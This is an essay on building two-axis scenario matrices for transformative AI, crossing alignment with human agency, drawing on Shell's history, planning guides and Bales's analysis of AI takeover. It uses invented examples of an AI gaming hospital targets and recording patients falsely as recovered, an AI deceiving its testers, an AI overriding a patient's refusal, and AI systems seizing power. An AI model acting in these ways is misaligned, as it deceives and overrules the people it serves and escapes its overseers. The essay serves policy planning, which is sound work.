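# Two-axis scenario matrices for transformative AI: combining human agency and alignment

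## What is a two-axis scenario matrix, and why use one for AI?

A two-axis scenario matrix is a grid that describes four possible futures. Planners make one by choosing two factors whose course they cannot foresee, giving each factor two contrasting ends, and crossing them, so that every cell pairs one end of the first factor with one end of the second. Oil companies, charities and international organisations have all drawn such grids. For transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution or more, one possible pair of factors is whether AI systems turn out aligned and whether people keep their agency:

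| | AI systems are aligned | AI systems are misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| People keep agency | Aligned, agency kept: AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and people go on making the choices that matter, singly and together. | Misaligned, agency kept: AI systems pursue things that nobody intended, but people can still notice, refuse and correct them. |
| People lose agency | Aligned, agency lost: AI systems faithfully carry out their users' wishes, while the decisions that shape society slip out of most people's hands. | Misaligned, agency lost: AI systems pursue things that nobody intended, and people no longer have the means to stop them. |

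Planners call each cell a quadrant. The wording in these four is only an illustration, since no standard version of the grid exists.

Human agency here means people's ability to make and carry out choices that shape their lives and their collective future. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines the related concept of human autonomy as the practical ability to form one's own beliefs, values and goals and act on them, without improper outside pressure and with real options for changing one's situation. It defines collective autonomy in the same way for groups. Individual autonomy can exist without collective autonomy. For example, someone might run their household as they please in a country whose voters no longer decide anything important.

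Alignment is the degree to which AI systems pursue what the relevant people intend or value. Bengio and colleagues allow those people to be developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. The grid above considers only the intentions of developers and users. If alignment instead meant serving the values of a whole society, AI that ended self-government in a society that valued it could hardly be called aligned, so fewer scenarios would fit the "aligned, agency lost" quadrant.

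### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario is a description of one possible future and how it comes about, not a prediction that it will happen. The term is often used more loosely. In *The current state of scenario development*, Bishop, Hines and Collins (2007) found more than two dozen definitions in the literature and settled on a product that describes a possible future state, how it might come about, or both. By that standard, a label such as "aligned, agency lost" is only a starting point, because someone still has to work out who lost agency, to whom, and how.

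A forecast is a statement of how likely a defined outcome is by a given date, such as "There is a 30% chance that AI systems will do most office work by 2035" (the number is invented). People can check whether the outcome happened by that date, and with enough forecasts they can judge how accurate the forecaster is.

Scenario planners work out what could happen, whereas forecasters estimate how likely it is. For example, a traveller with a plane to catch may find the road to the airport clear or jammed, and the flight may leave on time or late. That gives four scenarios, and the traveller misses the plane only if the road is jammed and the flight leaves on time. The traveller can identify that scenario, and think of taking the train instead, without any statistics. But deciding how early to leave requires some idea of how often the road jams.

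A forecast can be just as unhelpful on its own. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, points out that knowing an event has a 20% chance of happening does little to help a decision-maker judge whether a particular course of action would change that chance. The report suggests that forecasters instead ask how the odds change under different policies, which already brings scenarios into the forecasting.

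Scenario planners judge their work by a different standard from forecasters. In *What If?* (2004), Scearce and Fulton describe scenarios as hypotheses, used in sets of three or four, and hold that a good set helps an organisation learn, adapt and act, whether or not any of the stories comes true. That is a reasonable standard for planning, but it means that events can't discredit a set of scenarios as they can a forecast, and that a quadrant's vividness is no evidence of its likelihood. Whether planners should attach probabilities to quadrants is a long-running dispute.

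### From Shell to the standard method

Scenarios were in use before the two-axis matrix. Herman Kahn, an American game theorist who worked at RAND, is usually credited with originating them, though Gaston Berger and Bertrand de Jouvenel were developing a similar method in France at the same time. According to an article in *Harvard Business Review* (2013), the American approach came to assign likelihoods to outcomes, while the French one focused on what ought to happen. Pierre Wack and Edward Newland, two planners at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, knew both approaches but instead required first that a scenario be plausible, meaning that it could happen given what people know.

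Shell had turned to scenarios after trouble with its ordinary planning. From 1965 the company used a system called Unified Planning Machinery, which covered six years, the first in detail and the next five in outline. Six years is short for a business that builds refineries, and experimental studies of the year 2000 suggested that the oil market would shift from favouring buyers to favouring sellers. So Shell asked a dozen of its largest operating companies and business sectors to try looking 15 years ahead.

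Wack led the exercise for Shell Française in Paris, and the later grids derive from the one he drew there. One axis was the availability of natural gas, large or small. The other was the French oil regime, which might stay the same or liberalise. Wack's own account, *Scenarios* (1985), makes the reasons for the pair fairly clear. Gas was the only fuel that could compete with oil, and French rules favoured national companies and held down Shell's market share, though membership of the European Community might force France to change them. How he chose these two factors over others is less clear, and the handbook *Exploring the Use of Scenarios* notes that no working notes survive. The handbook dates the grid to 1968, whereas Wack's exhibit is headed "1970 scenarios". Andersson's history, *Ghost in a Shell*, puts the first of Shell's long-range exercises in 1967.

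Wack was unimpressed by the result. Working out all four scenarios in the usual detail would have almost quadrupled the planners' workload. Worse, he recalled, combining two obvious uncertainties produced only obvious, simplistic and conflicting strategies. He came to call such scenarios "first-generation", meaning that they helped people understand a situation and ask better questions about it but were of little use for making decisions.

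The exercise did give him a habit of separating the uncertain from the predetermined. By predetermined, he meant events that have already happened but whose consequences have yet to arrive. His example was heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Anyone who knows about the rain knows that something extraordinary will happen within two days at Rishikesh, at the foot of the Himalayas, and some days later in the cities downstream.

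The first scenarios for Shell's top managers then had as little effect as the French ones, so Wack's team began studying the main actors in the oil market one at a time. They concluded, for example, that Iran's reserves would begin to fall and that it would shift from expanding production to raising prices. When the oil crisis came in 1973, Shell's management was ready for the event, though not for its timing. If scenarios deserve credit for this, more of it seems to belong to the slow study of what each actor wanted than to the crossing of two uncertainties.

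Peter Schwartz contributed a good deal to the grid's later success. He headed scenario planning at Shell from 1982 to 1986 and co-founded Global Business Network, a California consulting firm, in 1987. According to Scearce and Fulton, the firm codified the process and began to teach it in public courses. Participants list the driving forces, which are the factors that will shape the future under study, and choose the two that seem both most important and most uncertain as the grid's axes. The guide's sample grid uses the size of government and the strength of the economy. A strong economy with bigger government might bring a solid safety net and a narrower income gap. With a weak economy and less government, social services might crumble, or local groups might invent replacements out of necessity, so one quadrant can hold quite different stories.

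Schwartz's book *The Art of the Long View* (1991) popularized the method. According to Bishop and colleagues, the method had become the default technique by 2007, and they quoted another writer who called it the "gold standard of corporate scenario generation". They also regretted that most practitioners did not know it was one of more than two dozen techniques.

A US government report cited in the *Harvard Business Review* article estimated that 85% of the scenario studies it surveyed derived from Shell's process, though that figure covers the whole process, not just the grid. Ramirez and Wilkinson (2014), in *Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method*, observed that researchers call the grid the "standard" approach even though its users interpret it in significantly different ways. The grid belongs to the intuitive logics tradition, in which planners build plausible stories from driving forces,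 usually with a two-axis matrix. Intuitive logics is still the standard scenario method, according to Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026) in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*.

### Why planners reach for it with AI

People usually learn how far to trust a forecaster by comparing old forecasts with what happened. For transformative AI there is almost nothing to compare, because no society has been through it, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Expert forecasts are correspondingly unstable. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. For the similar-sounding question of when labour would be fully automated, the median was 2116, a date that had moved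 by 48 years. Rewording a question could shift the estimates by 10 to 15 years. The survey is three years old and AI has advanced a lot since, but the instability of its answers is the reason to be wary of planning around any single date.

Only some of the disagreement comes from people meaning different things by the same words. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisations, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about both timing and risk. Such a group will not agree on the probability of "misaligned, agency lost", but its members may well agree on what the quadrant would contain and what they would wish they had done beforehand. Defence planners, similarly, argue about how likely a crisis over Taiwan is but prepare for one regardless.

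Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": governments that act early on AI risk entrenching measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Scenarios partly address this dilemma because planners can check how a policy would fare in each future before they know which one is coming. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, recommends that policymakers use scenarios to stress-test policies in this way.

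Suppose a law requires a human official to approve every AI decision about welfare payments. In the "misaligned, agency kept" scenario, the official catches errors and the law is worthwhile. In the "aligned, agency lost" scenario, the official may still sign every form but can no longer judge what is on it. A planner who considered only misaligned AI would probably miss the second case.

But urgency can also be a reason not to use scenario thinking. Scearce and Fulton advise against it when a situation is too pressing for a reflective conversation. Early in 2026, Sarma and colleagues noted that some leaders of AI companies expected artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people) within one to four years. If those leaders are right, a year-long planning exercise could use up much of the time it was meant to save.

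### How rare this pair of axes is

Few published grids cross human agency with alignment. Most institutional exercises cross other factors or don't use a grid. The OECD (2024) built four AI scenarios with safety and responsibility on one axis and inclusion and access on the other. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) picks three axes for each type of crisis from a set of six, which includes whether some actor intends the outcome and whether a human must approve the consequential action. CFG wrote five scenarios and treated human agency as something AI affects rather than as an axis.

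The OECD's grid has one ideal quadrant, one worst case and two in which one goal is achieved at the expense of the other. An agency-by-alignment grid tends to follow the same pattern, since few people want misaligned AI or the loss of human agency. *Exploring the Use of Scenarios* warns that yes-or-no endpoints easily produce futures that are simply good or bad, and suggests describing each endpoint in several phrases so that the two differ in kind.

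The closest published case is an essay from November 2023 in a collection by Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University in North Carolina. The essay is built around two questions about 2040: can humans say no to AI, and can AI say no to humans? The first, which is close to agency, is whether citizens can see the part AI plays in their daily lives and make choices about it. The second is whether an AI system can recognise that an instruction would break the law or violate human rights, and refuse it. This idea comes from the American armed forces, which train their members to refuse illegal orders.

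| Essay's scenario | Can humans say no? | Can AI say no? | Nearest quadrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful Choices | Yes | Yes | Aligned, agency kept |
| AI as Infrastructure | Yes | No | Misaligned, agency kept |
| Angel on the King's Shoulder | No | Yes | Aligned, agency lost |
| And Then It Got Worse | No | No | Misaligned, agency lost |

The match is only approximate in the two rows where AI cannot refuse. A system that carries out every order is misaligned with the law or with the people an order harms, but it may be perfectly aligned with the intentions of whoever gave the order. The essay's author thought "And Then It Got Worse" was depressingly close to conditions in the 2020s, and expected any AI catastrophe to come from the greed and short-term decisions of the people operating the systems. Under the narrow definition of alignment used in the opening grid, much of that fourth scenario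 would belong under "aligned, agency lost".

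## How is the matrix built, step by step?

Anyone can draw a grid of human agency against alignment in a minute. In the intuitive logics tradition, though, planners start with a question that somebody needs to answer, and the axes appear only after a good deal of other work. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, describe the procedure in eight stages, after a 2018 account by the management scholars George Cairns and George Wright:

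1. Agree on the focal issue, which is the question that the exercise should help to answer.
2. List the driving forces that bear on it.
3. Group the forces into clusters. Each cluster shows how some forces cause others and ends in a single outcome.
4. Give each cluster two extreme but plausible outcomes.
5. Rank the clusters by their impact on the focal issue and by how uncertain their outcomes are.
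6. Cross the top two clusters to make the matrix.
7. Add descriptors to each quadrant.
8. Turn the descriptors into four narratives that explain how each future came about.

Suppose a mid-sized democracy that uses a lot of AI, but buys most of it from foreign companies, runs such an exercise on transformative AI. Its focal question is "What should a national government prepare for by 2040?" The forces, scores and stories below are invented, and other participants might well end up with a different pair of axes.

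### From a focal issue to clusters

The answers depend partly on who takes part. Cairns and Wright, in *Making scenario interventions matter*, worry about people who are affected by the focal issue but have no part in the central decisions. A cabinet office might list cyberattacks and tax revenue first among the driving forces, while disabled people who depend on public services might start with no longer having an official they can phone. Both answers are sensible, so suppose the government invites both groups.

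The next difficulty is deciding what counts as a driving force. *Building scenarios for environmental, nature and spatial planning policy* (Dammers, van 't Klooster et al., 2019) reserves the term for developments that matter a lot to the issue but over which the responsible policymakers have little or no influence. Alignment easily meets that test here, because foreign companies do most of the work that determines what AI systems pursue. Agency fits less well, because a government can pass laws about who decides what and so partly controls the outcome.

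In their guidance for the Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL, Dammers and colleagues accept that public bodies can't usually separate policy from context as neatly as companies can. One of their solutions is to assume that the main lines of recent policy continue in every scenario, with small differences in emphasis. The agency axis would then cover what happens to people's choices if the government carries on much as before. If each quadrant had its own new laws, readers couldn't tell whether an effect came from the laws or the AI.

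The participants then list forces such as competition between AI developers, progress in alignment research, officials' reliance on AI advice, who owns the AI systems, the price of AI labour, hostility between great powers, and the ageing of the population. The list soon becomes unmanageable, since seven forces that can each rise or fall already give 2⁷, or 128, combinations. Dammers and colleagues normally keep only the strongest five to seven, arguing that each extra force complicates the analysis more and explains less.

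"Human agency" can emerge in the third stage, when participants draw arrows between the forces, even if nobody suggested it. How much officials rely on AI advice affects how much practice they get in deciding for themselves, which affects how well they can overrule a bad recommendation. That in turn affects how far people still make the decisions that shape their lives. This last item is the cluster's outcome. According to Serious Insights, a consultant's site, clusters tend to become strong candidates for an axis even if none of their items ranked highest alone.

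At this stage the clusters are neutral. In an example from Derbyshire and colleagues, a cluster that ends in deaths from coronavirus shows what affects the number of deaths without indicating whether it goes up or down. Likewise, the agency cluster should contain "how much practice officials get" rather than "officials lose their skills", since the second wording describes only one end of the axis.

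Participants also have to decide where each force belongs. For example, people's ability to switch an AI system off could go under agency or alignment. UNDP, the United Nations' development agency, says in its guide to the method that the drivers on the two axes should be independent and not overlap in scope or effects. If participants put the off switch in both clusters, the axes would tend to move together, and the "misaligned, agency kept" quadrant would be hard to fill. They therefore put the switch under agency and limit the alignment cluster to what the systems pursue. This removes the overlap in definitions but doesn't make the two outcomes independent, since a misaligned system might well interfere with the switch.

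### Choosing the top two

In the fourth stage, each cluster gets two directional versions, which lead to "the two most extreme, yet still plausible" outcomes within the time horizon. An experiment in the same paper suggests that asking for "plausible" outcomes broadens people's thinking only slightly more than asking for "probable" ones. The outcomes may be numbers, such as deaths per month, or contrasts in words. Participants could express the jobs cluster as the share of adults who live mainly on wages, but they would probably need words for alignment and agency.

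For the ranking, UNDP suggests that the team discuss each driver and score it from 1 to 5 for impact and for certainty. The table lists uncertainty scores instead, so that a high score counts in a cluster's favour in both columns.

| Cluster | Extreme outcomes by 2040 | Impact | Uncertainty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | AI systems do what developers and users intend, or often pursue something else | 5 | 5 | First axis |
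| Human agency | People make and can reverse the main decisions, or merely confirm what AI systems have settled | 5 | 4 | Second axis |
| Great-power relations | Shared rules on AI, or embargoes and sabotage | 4 | 4 | Dropped |
| Jobs and incomes | Most adults live on wages, or few do | 4 | 3 | Dropped |
| AI capability | AI does nearly all office work, or nearly all work of any kind | 5 | 2 | Dropped |
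| Ageing population | Slightly more pensioners than expected, or slightly fewer | 3 | 1 | Dropped |

The participants eliminate the ageing population first. Everyone who will draw a pension in 2040 is already alive, so ageing is close to what Wack called predetermined. AI capability scores low on uncertainty because the exercise already assumes transformative AI. The participants expect incomes to depend heavily on who controls AI, so they see the jobs cluster as less uncertain once they know what happens to agency. Great-power relations falls one point short of becoming an axis.

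Six clusters allow 15 pairs of axes, and a small change in the scores can change which pair is chosen. Suppose a lawyer on the team correctly points out that national law already guarantees human review of important decisions. The others then lower the uncertainty of agency from 4 to 2, even though the law can't guarantee that the human reviewer understands the case. Agency now totals 7, great-power relations replaces it as an axis, and the government plans for a different set of futures.

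*Dealing with prognostic uncertainty* (van Asselt, Mesman and van 't Klooster, 2007) records something similar in a Dutch planning meeting. Participants were discussing effects on health and ecosystems that they did not know well. One fell back on a norm that European policymakers had agreed. A colleague objected that this was hiding behind the norm and didn't solve the problem. The first replied that at least "we have got rid of that very large uncertainty".

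UNDP's way of judging certainty can have the same problem. It treats a driver as highly certain if most team members agree on how it will develop, and as highly uncertain if they disagree. Agreement is easy to observe, but people may agree because they have all read the same reports. UNDP warns against overconfidence and recommends also looking at data and trends. Bringing in an outsider who disagrees with the whole team would probably help more than another round of scoring.

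The item with the highest score does not always make a good axis. In a project on the future of learning for the University System of Georgia, participants gave the most votes to the source of education funding. According to Serious Insights, this item turned out to concern how openly the funder behaved, which offered little to scenarios about learning. Choosing the final pair therefore takes some judgement about whether it will produce four futures that differ in ways the decision-maker cares about.

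### From four cells to four stories

Crossing the two clusters is quick. Describing each quadrant takes longer, and the descriptions include the clusters that were dropped earlier. According to Dammers and colleagues, the remaining driving forces in each quadrant should develop consistently with the two on the axes. They cite the Dutch Delta scenarios, which cross economic growth with climate change. The planners placed the four futures on those two axes and then added population, energy and European climate policy.

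| Quadrant | What the government finds in 2040 |
|---|---|
| Aligned, agency kept | AI does most of the analysis, officials can redo any part of it, and parliament quarrels over how to share the gains. |
| Aligned, agency lost | Services are quick and accurate, parliament passes what AI systems draft, and few people could say why a rule exists. |
| Misaligned, agency kept | AI faults are frequent and costly, ministries can still work by hand, and incomes lag behind expectations. |
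| Misaligned, agency lost | AI systems run payments and the power supply towards ends that nobody chose, and officials can't run either without them. |

The next step is to write a narrative of how the country got there. Here is one possible narrative for "misaligned, agency kept". By 2031 the ageing population has left hospitals short of staff, and the health ministry buys an AI system to manage beds. Waiting times fall, but the system has learned to meet its targets by sending patients home too early and recording them as recovered, which neither its developer nor the ministry intended. Nurses in two regions notice because their hospitals still keep their own records. The ministry takes the system out of service within a month, at great expense, and a trade dispute delays the replacement by a year. Parliament then requires every hospital to practise running without AI twice a year. By 2040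 the country uses AI more cautiously than it had planned to, and taxpayers complain about the cost.

Ageing and great-power relations were dropped as axes, but both still help shape this story. UNDP recommends including drivers left off the axes in this way, especially those with high impact and high certainty. In its example of a high-tech future, people displaced by climate change still move to cities and strain even the most advanced ones. Other scenario methods keep more factors throughout.

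The story also suggests that the government should prepare by keeping records and skills that don't depend on AI, which partly answers the focal question. Cairns and Wright would ask four more questions about the story, taken from the social scientist Bent Flyvbjerg. Where are we going? Is this desirable? What should be done? Who gains and who loses, and by which mechanisms of power? In the hospital story the patients lost, while managers looked good as long as waiting times fell. A team that asked only how the technology failed could miss the managers' reasons for not looking closely. Cairns and Wright acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that this extended method works better in practice, but the questions take little effort to ask.

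### Grid or frames

Planners may still disagree about what the lines of a finished matrix mean. Ramirez and Wilkinson contrast two readings, which they call grid and frames, and argue that the method is harder than it looks. *Exploring the Use of Scenarios* illustrates the distinction by labeling the ends of a grid's axes "yes" and "no" or "on" and "off", and the ends of a frame's axes "more" and "less" or "darker" and "lighter".

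If the matrix is read as a grid, the alignment axis separates futures in which AI systems are aligned from those in which they are not, and the agency axis separates futures in which people keep their agency from those in which they lose it. The team must then set a threshold. Suppose people in 2040 have no real say over welfare or taxation but still decide on war and peace. The team would have to classify their agency as either kept or lost. That is useful if the government wants a clear test of which future it is in, but the label will leave out either the control people have lost or the control they still have.

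When the axes are read as frames, they show direction and distance. The same country would sit in the "less agency" half, perhaps not far from the middle. That is a fairer description, but "less" needs a comparison, such as with 2026 or with what people expected. Each quadrant also covers a wide range of outcomes, so a mild nuisance may share a label with a catastrophe. For example, "less aligned" could cover both a bed-management system that games its targets and an AI system that deceives everyone who tests it, and a policy that works for one may be useless for the other. The team therefore has to say how far from the middle each story lies.

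Frames seem the better choice for agency, since people can lose it one decision at a time. The choice is less clear for alignment. Everyday faults come in degrees, but a government may mainly want to know whether it can trust a system with irreversible actions, which is closer to a yes-or-no question. A team can treat the two axes differently, provided everyone knows it has done so.

Besides the simply good and bad futures already mentioned, axes with yes-or-no ends easily produce a status quo scenario, according to *Exploring the Use of Scenarios*. On this matrix, the two mixed quadrants can look like a muddled version of the present, which readers may take for a forecast. Dammers and colleagues report that planners used to produce high, middle and low scenarios, and that users tended to treat the middle one as a prediction, ignore the rest, and be surprised when events took another course.

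The handbook's remedy is to describe each end of an axis in three or four phrases. One end of the agency axis might be a society where citizens and officials make the main decisions and can reverse them, services are slow, and politics is noisy. The other might be one where AI systems make most decisions and people confirm them, services are quick and even-handed, and opting out is impractical for most people. Each end now has advantages, and a reader can see why a society might drift towards the second, which isn't clear from the single word "lost".

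The remedy works less well for alignment, because misaligned AI has few attractions. One end could read "AI systems follow instructions closely, including foolish ones, and tests predict what they will do." The other could read "AI systems have picked up aims that nobody gave them, some of them harmless, and tests are a poor guide to what they will do." Adding "so ministries keep AI away from sensitive work" to the second description would bring in agency, and the "misaligned, agency lost" scenario would then contradict the description of its own axis.

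Extra phrases can add a second factor to an axis in this way, even in a published guide. UNDP's sample ends for the pace of AI adoption are "rapid, equitable adoption" and "slow, uneven adoption", so a country where AI spreads rapidly but only among the rich has no place on that axis. A team can catch such mistakes by asking whether each phrase at one end could also be true at the other.

### Three uses of the same axes

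In theory, a pair of axes helps people with different views of the future work within one structure. Van 't Klooster and van Asselt (2006) checked this in *Practicing the Scenario-Axes Technique*. For two years, they followed futurists building and using scenario axes at the Netherlands Institute for Spatial Research, one of the agencies that assess the country's future for its government.

The axes did not bring the futurists' perspectives together the way theorists and practitioners often suggest. The futurists understood the purpose of the axes in three different ways: as a "backbone", a "foundation" and a "building scaffold". These metaphors suggest that colleagues could differ widely over the same axes. A backbone runs through the finished scenarios and holds them together, a foundation also stays but leaves much of what is built on it open, and a scaffold comes down when the work is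 finished.

Someone who treats the axes as a backbone will want every episode of the hospital story to bear on agency or alignment, and may cut the trade dispute. Someone who treats them as a foundation will keep the dispute as long as the story still rests on misaligned AI and retained agency. Someone who treats them as a scaffold won't mind if the final story moves into another quadrant, or if the published version never mentions the axes. Colleagues who haven't discussed this could argue about the trade dispute without noticing that they disagree about the role of the axes.

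This evidence comes from one Dutch institute. Van Asselt and colleagues, who did fieldwork there and at three other Dutch institutes from 2001 to 2005, do not claim that Dutch practice is representative, but they doubt that it is unusual. They were thorough, recording and transcribing many meetings, collecting documents and e-mails, and taking some of their observations back to the futurists for comment. The people they watched were professionals, so a ministry running its first scenario workshop on AI is unlikely to be more consistent.

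The institute later merged into PBL, and van 't Klooster co-wrote PBL's 2019 guidance, which favours using the axes as a scaffold. Dammers and colleagues advise removing the axes once the scenarios are complete, because the choice and interpretation of axes often cause much disagreement and people find the axes very restrictive. That is reasonable if the client needs only the stories. If the government wants to compare its policies across agency and alignment, it will need the axes for as long as it uses the scenarios.

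### Naming the scenarios

Each scenario needs a name that busy people can remember, but a good name can easily imply more than the axes specify. One example in UNDP's guide crosses the pace of technological adoption with social cohesion. Fast adoption with high cohesion becomes "a thriving, inclusive digital society". With slow adoption, the cohesive society is "technologically stagnant" and the divided one is "innovation-starved". A cohesive society might also adopt technology slowly because its citizens voted to, and be content, but a writer who starts from the word "stagnant" is unlikely to think of that story.

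The Delta scenarios avoid most of this. They are named Busy, Steam, Rest and Warm, and the names of the two with low economic growth, Rest and Warm, don't sound negative. A Dutch sustainability study of 2004 instead built its scenarios on four world views and named them Global Market, Global Solidarity, Safe Region and Caring Region. "Safe" and "Caring" aren't neutral words, but a supporter of each world view could accept its name, so the approval is spread fairly evenly.

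The name of an AI scenario can shape readers' opinions before they read it. Someone who would enjoy living in "aligned, agency lost" might call it "Everything Handled", while someone who would hate it might prefer "Nobody Asked". Both names fit a country with excellent services and a parliament that passes whatever AI systems draft, but a minister who sees only the second will already think the scenario is bad. The plain label is biased too, because "lost" suggests that people wanted to keep what they may have given away gladly.

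A team can reduce the problem by using plain labels until the narratives are finished, then asking whoever finds each future most appealing to propose its name. If nobody finds a future appealing, as may happen with "misaligned, agency lost", a harsh name is probably fair.

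## What exactly do the agency and alignment axes measure?

The label "agency lost" doesn't specify who lost agency or what they could do before. Citizens who arrange their whole lives through AI systems might have more choice in their daily activities than they had in 2026, but less say over their laws. "Aligned" is also ambiguous, because a system can follow an instruction exactly and still harm whoever gave it. Tallam (2025), in *Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI*, points out that such words have no universal definition even when applied to humans, and that lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists each use them differently. A planning team has to choose its own definitions, and the same events can fall into different quadrants depending on which it chooses.

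### Whose agency, and over what?

People can have agency in their daily lives, over their institutions, or over the long-run future of humanity. In daily life, agency means choosing one's own work, friends and medical treatment. A public has agency over its institutions if it can change its laws and remove its rulers. Humanity has agency over its long-run future if humans, rather than AI systems, decide where civilisation goes. A public can keep power over its institutions while its members lose their everyday choices. In a democracy with failing services, for example, a voter may help remove a government but be unable to see a doctor.

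In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) uses two older ideas of power to work out what AI might take away. One person has "power over" another to the extent that they can get the other to do things they wouldn't otherwise do. "Power to" is the capacity to take a broad range of actions. Having power over people doesn't always disempower them. A basketball coach decides how the players train and who plays where, but the players have agreed to this and benefit from it.

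Bales distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment. Domination means someone has illegitimate power over a person. Incapacitation means people lose the power to build a flourishing life, including the ability to find food and shelter and form friendships. Disenfranchisement means humanity as a whole loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

Incapacitation corresponds fairly well to losing agency in daily life, and disenfranchisement to losing control of the long-run future. A public's loss of power over its institutions is harder to classify. Domination is the closest match, since a dictator surely has illegitimate power over the public, but a public can also lose control without anyone ruling it, if AI makes the world too complex for people to understand and shape. Bales accepts that both this and a group of humans using AI to seize power from everyone else are forms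 of disempowerment, but sets them aside to focus on AI systems that seize power themselves. In Bales's sense, humanity avoids disenfranchisement as long as some human is in charge, even a dictator acting on a whim. A government that used this definition for its agency axis would have to classify a successful coup with AI weapons as an outcome in which humans keep their agency.

Where a scenario falls on the agency axis also depends on how much space and time we consider. In one of Bales's scenarios, humans keep most of the Earth's resources and run a flourishing society, while AI systems control the rest of the Milky Way. Bales calls humanity largely disenfranchised here, but grants that some people would disagree. A ministry planning for 2040 can ignore this question, which matters to people who care mainly about the next million years.

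The two kinds of power can also move in opposite directions. Suppose an AI system runs a country's payments and doubles everyone's income. It could cut anyone off without answering to anybody, but it never does. People's power to do things has grown, but according to some philosophers whom Bales cites, the ability to control people counts as domination even if nobody uses it. The country has moved towards "agency kept" if the axis measures people's options, but towards "agency lost" if it measures freedom from unaccountable power. Bales concentrates on domination that somebody exercises, which is easier to observe, but a government might reasonably want to know about the ability to control people before anyone uses it.

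This distinction also means that growing AI power can't be treated as a measure of shrinking human agency. Bales shows that doing so confuses power over others with power to do things. Whenever one party gains illegitimate power over another, the other loses out. But when a researcher discovers a cure for cancer, the researcher gains wealth and influence and the patients gain too. AI systems mostly stand to acquire power to do things, so human agency could grow alongside it.

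Bales examines how people might still lose agency in the process. AI systems might control people to use their labour or stop them interfering. This would be worthwhile only if the systems were strong enough to overpower people but weak enough to need their work or be threatened by their resistance, and if force achieved more for the systems than trade. Otherwise, AI systems might take resources that people need. Severe losses are most likely if the systems have what Bales calls broadly scoped goals, which cover long periods and large scales. An AI trader that aims to make as much money as possible, for ever, has such a goal, unlike an AI adviser that aims to give good advice in the next minute.

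Bales assumes throughout that AI systems have no concern for human flourishing, and still finds the case for radical disempowerment speculative. So a planner whose definition of alignment includes that concern shouldn't assume that the "misaligned, agency kept" quadrant is empty.

### Instructions, interests and values

Alignment can mean following instructions, serving someone's interests, or acting on broader values. Suppose a nurse quarrels with a manager and at midnight asks an AI assistant to write and send a resignation letter. An assistant that follows instructions sends it. One that serves the nurse's interests may suggest waiting until morning. One that acts on broader values may also mention that nobody else can cover tomorrow's intensive care shift.

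Each meaning has its own difficulty. Instructions are often incomplete, so a system may follow them literally and miss the intention, as the bed-management system in the earlier story did when it met its targets by sending patients home too early. If alignment means serving interests, someone has to judge what those interests are, and an AI system that makes the judgement itself may overrule the person it serves. Broader values are the hardest to define because people disagree about them. No welfare system can fully satisfy both those who want generous benefits and those who want low taxes, though it might follow a procedure that both groups accept.

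The planner also has to decide whose instructions, interests or values count. For example, a ministry might use a foreign company's AI system to choose its software suppliers. The official wants a quick answer, the company wants to sell more of its own products, the government wants to depend less on foreign firms, and taxpayers want value for money. If the system steers the contract to its developer, it may be aligned with the company and misaligned with everyone else.

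Some failures could go on either axis. In Tallam's account of fatal crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, drivers tried to override the system at a late stage, but its design could make their intervention too late or ineffective. Tallam calls this a misalignment between the system's autonomy and people's ability to correct it. The planning team in the previous section put the off switch under agency, so it would count the same crash as a loss of human control. Either choice is workable, but a team that reads reports by several experts may find the same failure recorded on different axes.

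### Three cases that change quadrant

The following three cases are invented. In the first, an AI system faithfully carries out a dictator's orders, including orders to arrest journalists. In the second, a hospital patient with a serious infection refuses antibiotics, but the AI system that runs the ward adds them to the drip anyway, and the patient recovers. In the third, a factory manager orders an AI system to empty untreated waste into a river. It obeys, and villagers downstream can no longer fish in the river or drink from it.

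| Case | Alignment means | Agency means | Quadrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | Obeying the user | Humans decide where civilisation goes | Aligned, agency kept |
| Dictator | Obeying the user | The public controls its institutions | Aligned, agency lost |
| Dictator | Acting on the whole public's values | The public controls its institutions | Misaligned, agency lost |
| Patient | Serving the patient's interests | The patient can go on to build a good life | Aligned, agency kept |
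| Patient | Serving the patient's interests | The patient chooses the treatment | Aligned, agency lost |
| Patient | Following the patient's instructions | The patient chooses the treatment | Misaligned, agency lost |
| Harmful order | Obeying the user | The manager's choices take effect | Aligned, agency kept |
| Harmful order | Obeying the user | The villagers can live as they choose | Aligned, agency lost |
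| Harmful order | Acting on the whole public's values | The villagers can live as they choose | Misaligned, agency lost |

The remaining combination in each case gives "misaligned, agency kept", so each case can fall in any of the four quadrants even though its facts stay the same.

Defining alignment narrowly, as obedience to the user, is useful in the case of a dictator who controls AI. It makes clear that the problem is the person giving the orders and that more obedient AI would make things worse. If alignment means acting on the public's values, the case counts as misaligned, and a planner may conclude that the country needs better engineers. The drawback of the narrow definition is that many readers take "aligned" to mean "good", however often they are told otherwise.

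The patient's case is harder. Bales mostly stays neutral on what makes power over someone illegitimate, but discusses a view on which power used for that person's benefit isn't domination. By that standard, the ward system did not dominate the patient. But the patient said no, whereas the basketball players agreed to their coach's authority. Most people would probably see a loss of agency here, even though the patient can now do far more than someone who died of the infection. A team that disagrees is measuring how well people's lives go rather than who decides.

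In the first grid, aligned AI does what its developers and users intend, but those intentions can conflict, as with the harmful order. If the developer has forbidden illegal dumping and the manager demands it, no system can do what both intend, so the planner has to say which of them takes priority. If the developer's rules rank above the user's orders, a system that obeys the manager is misaligned. That ranking would also let a foreign company decide which orders a country's own officials may give.

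### Measuring agency

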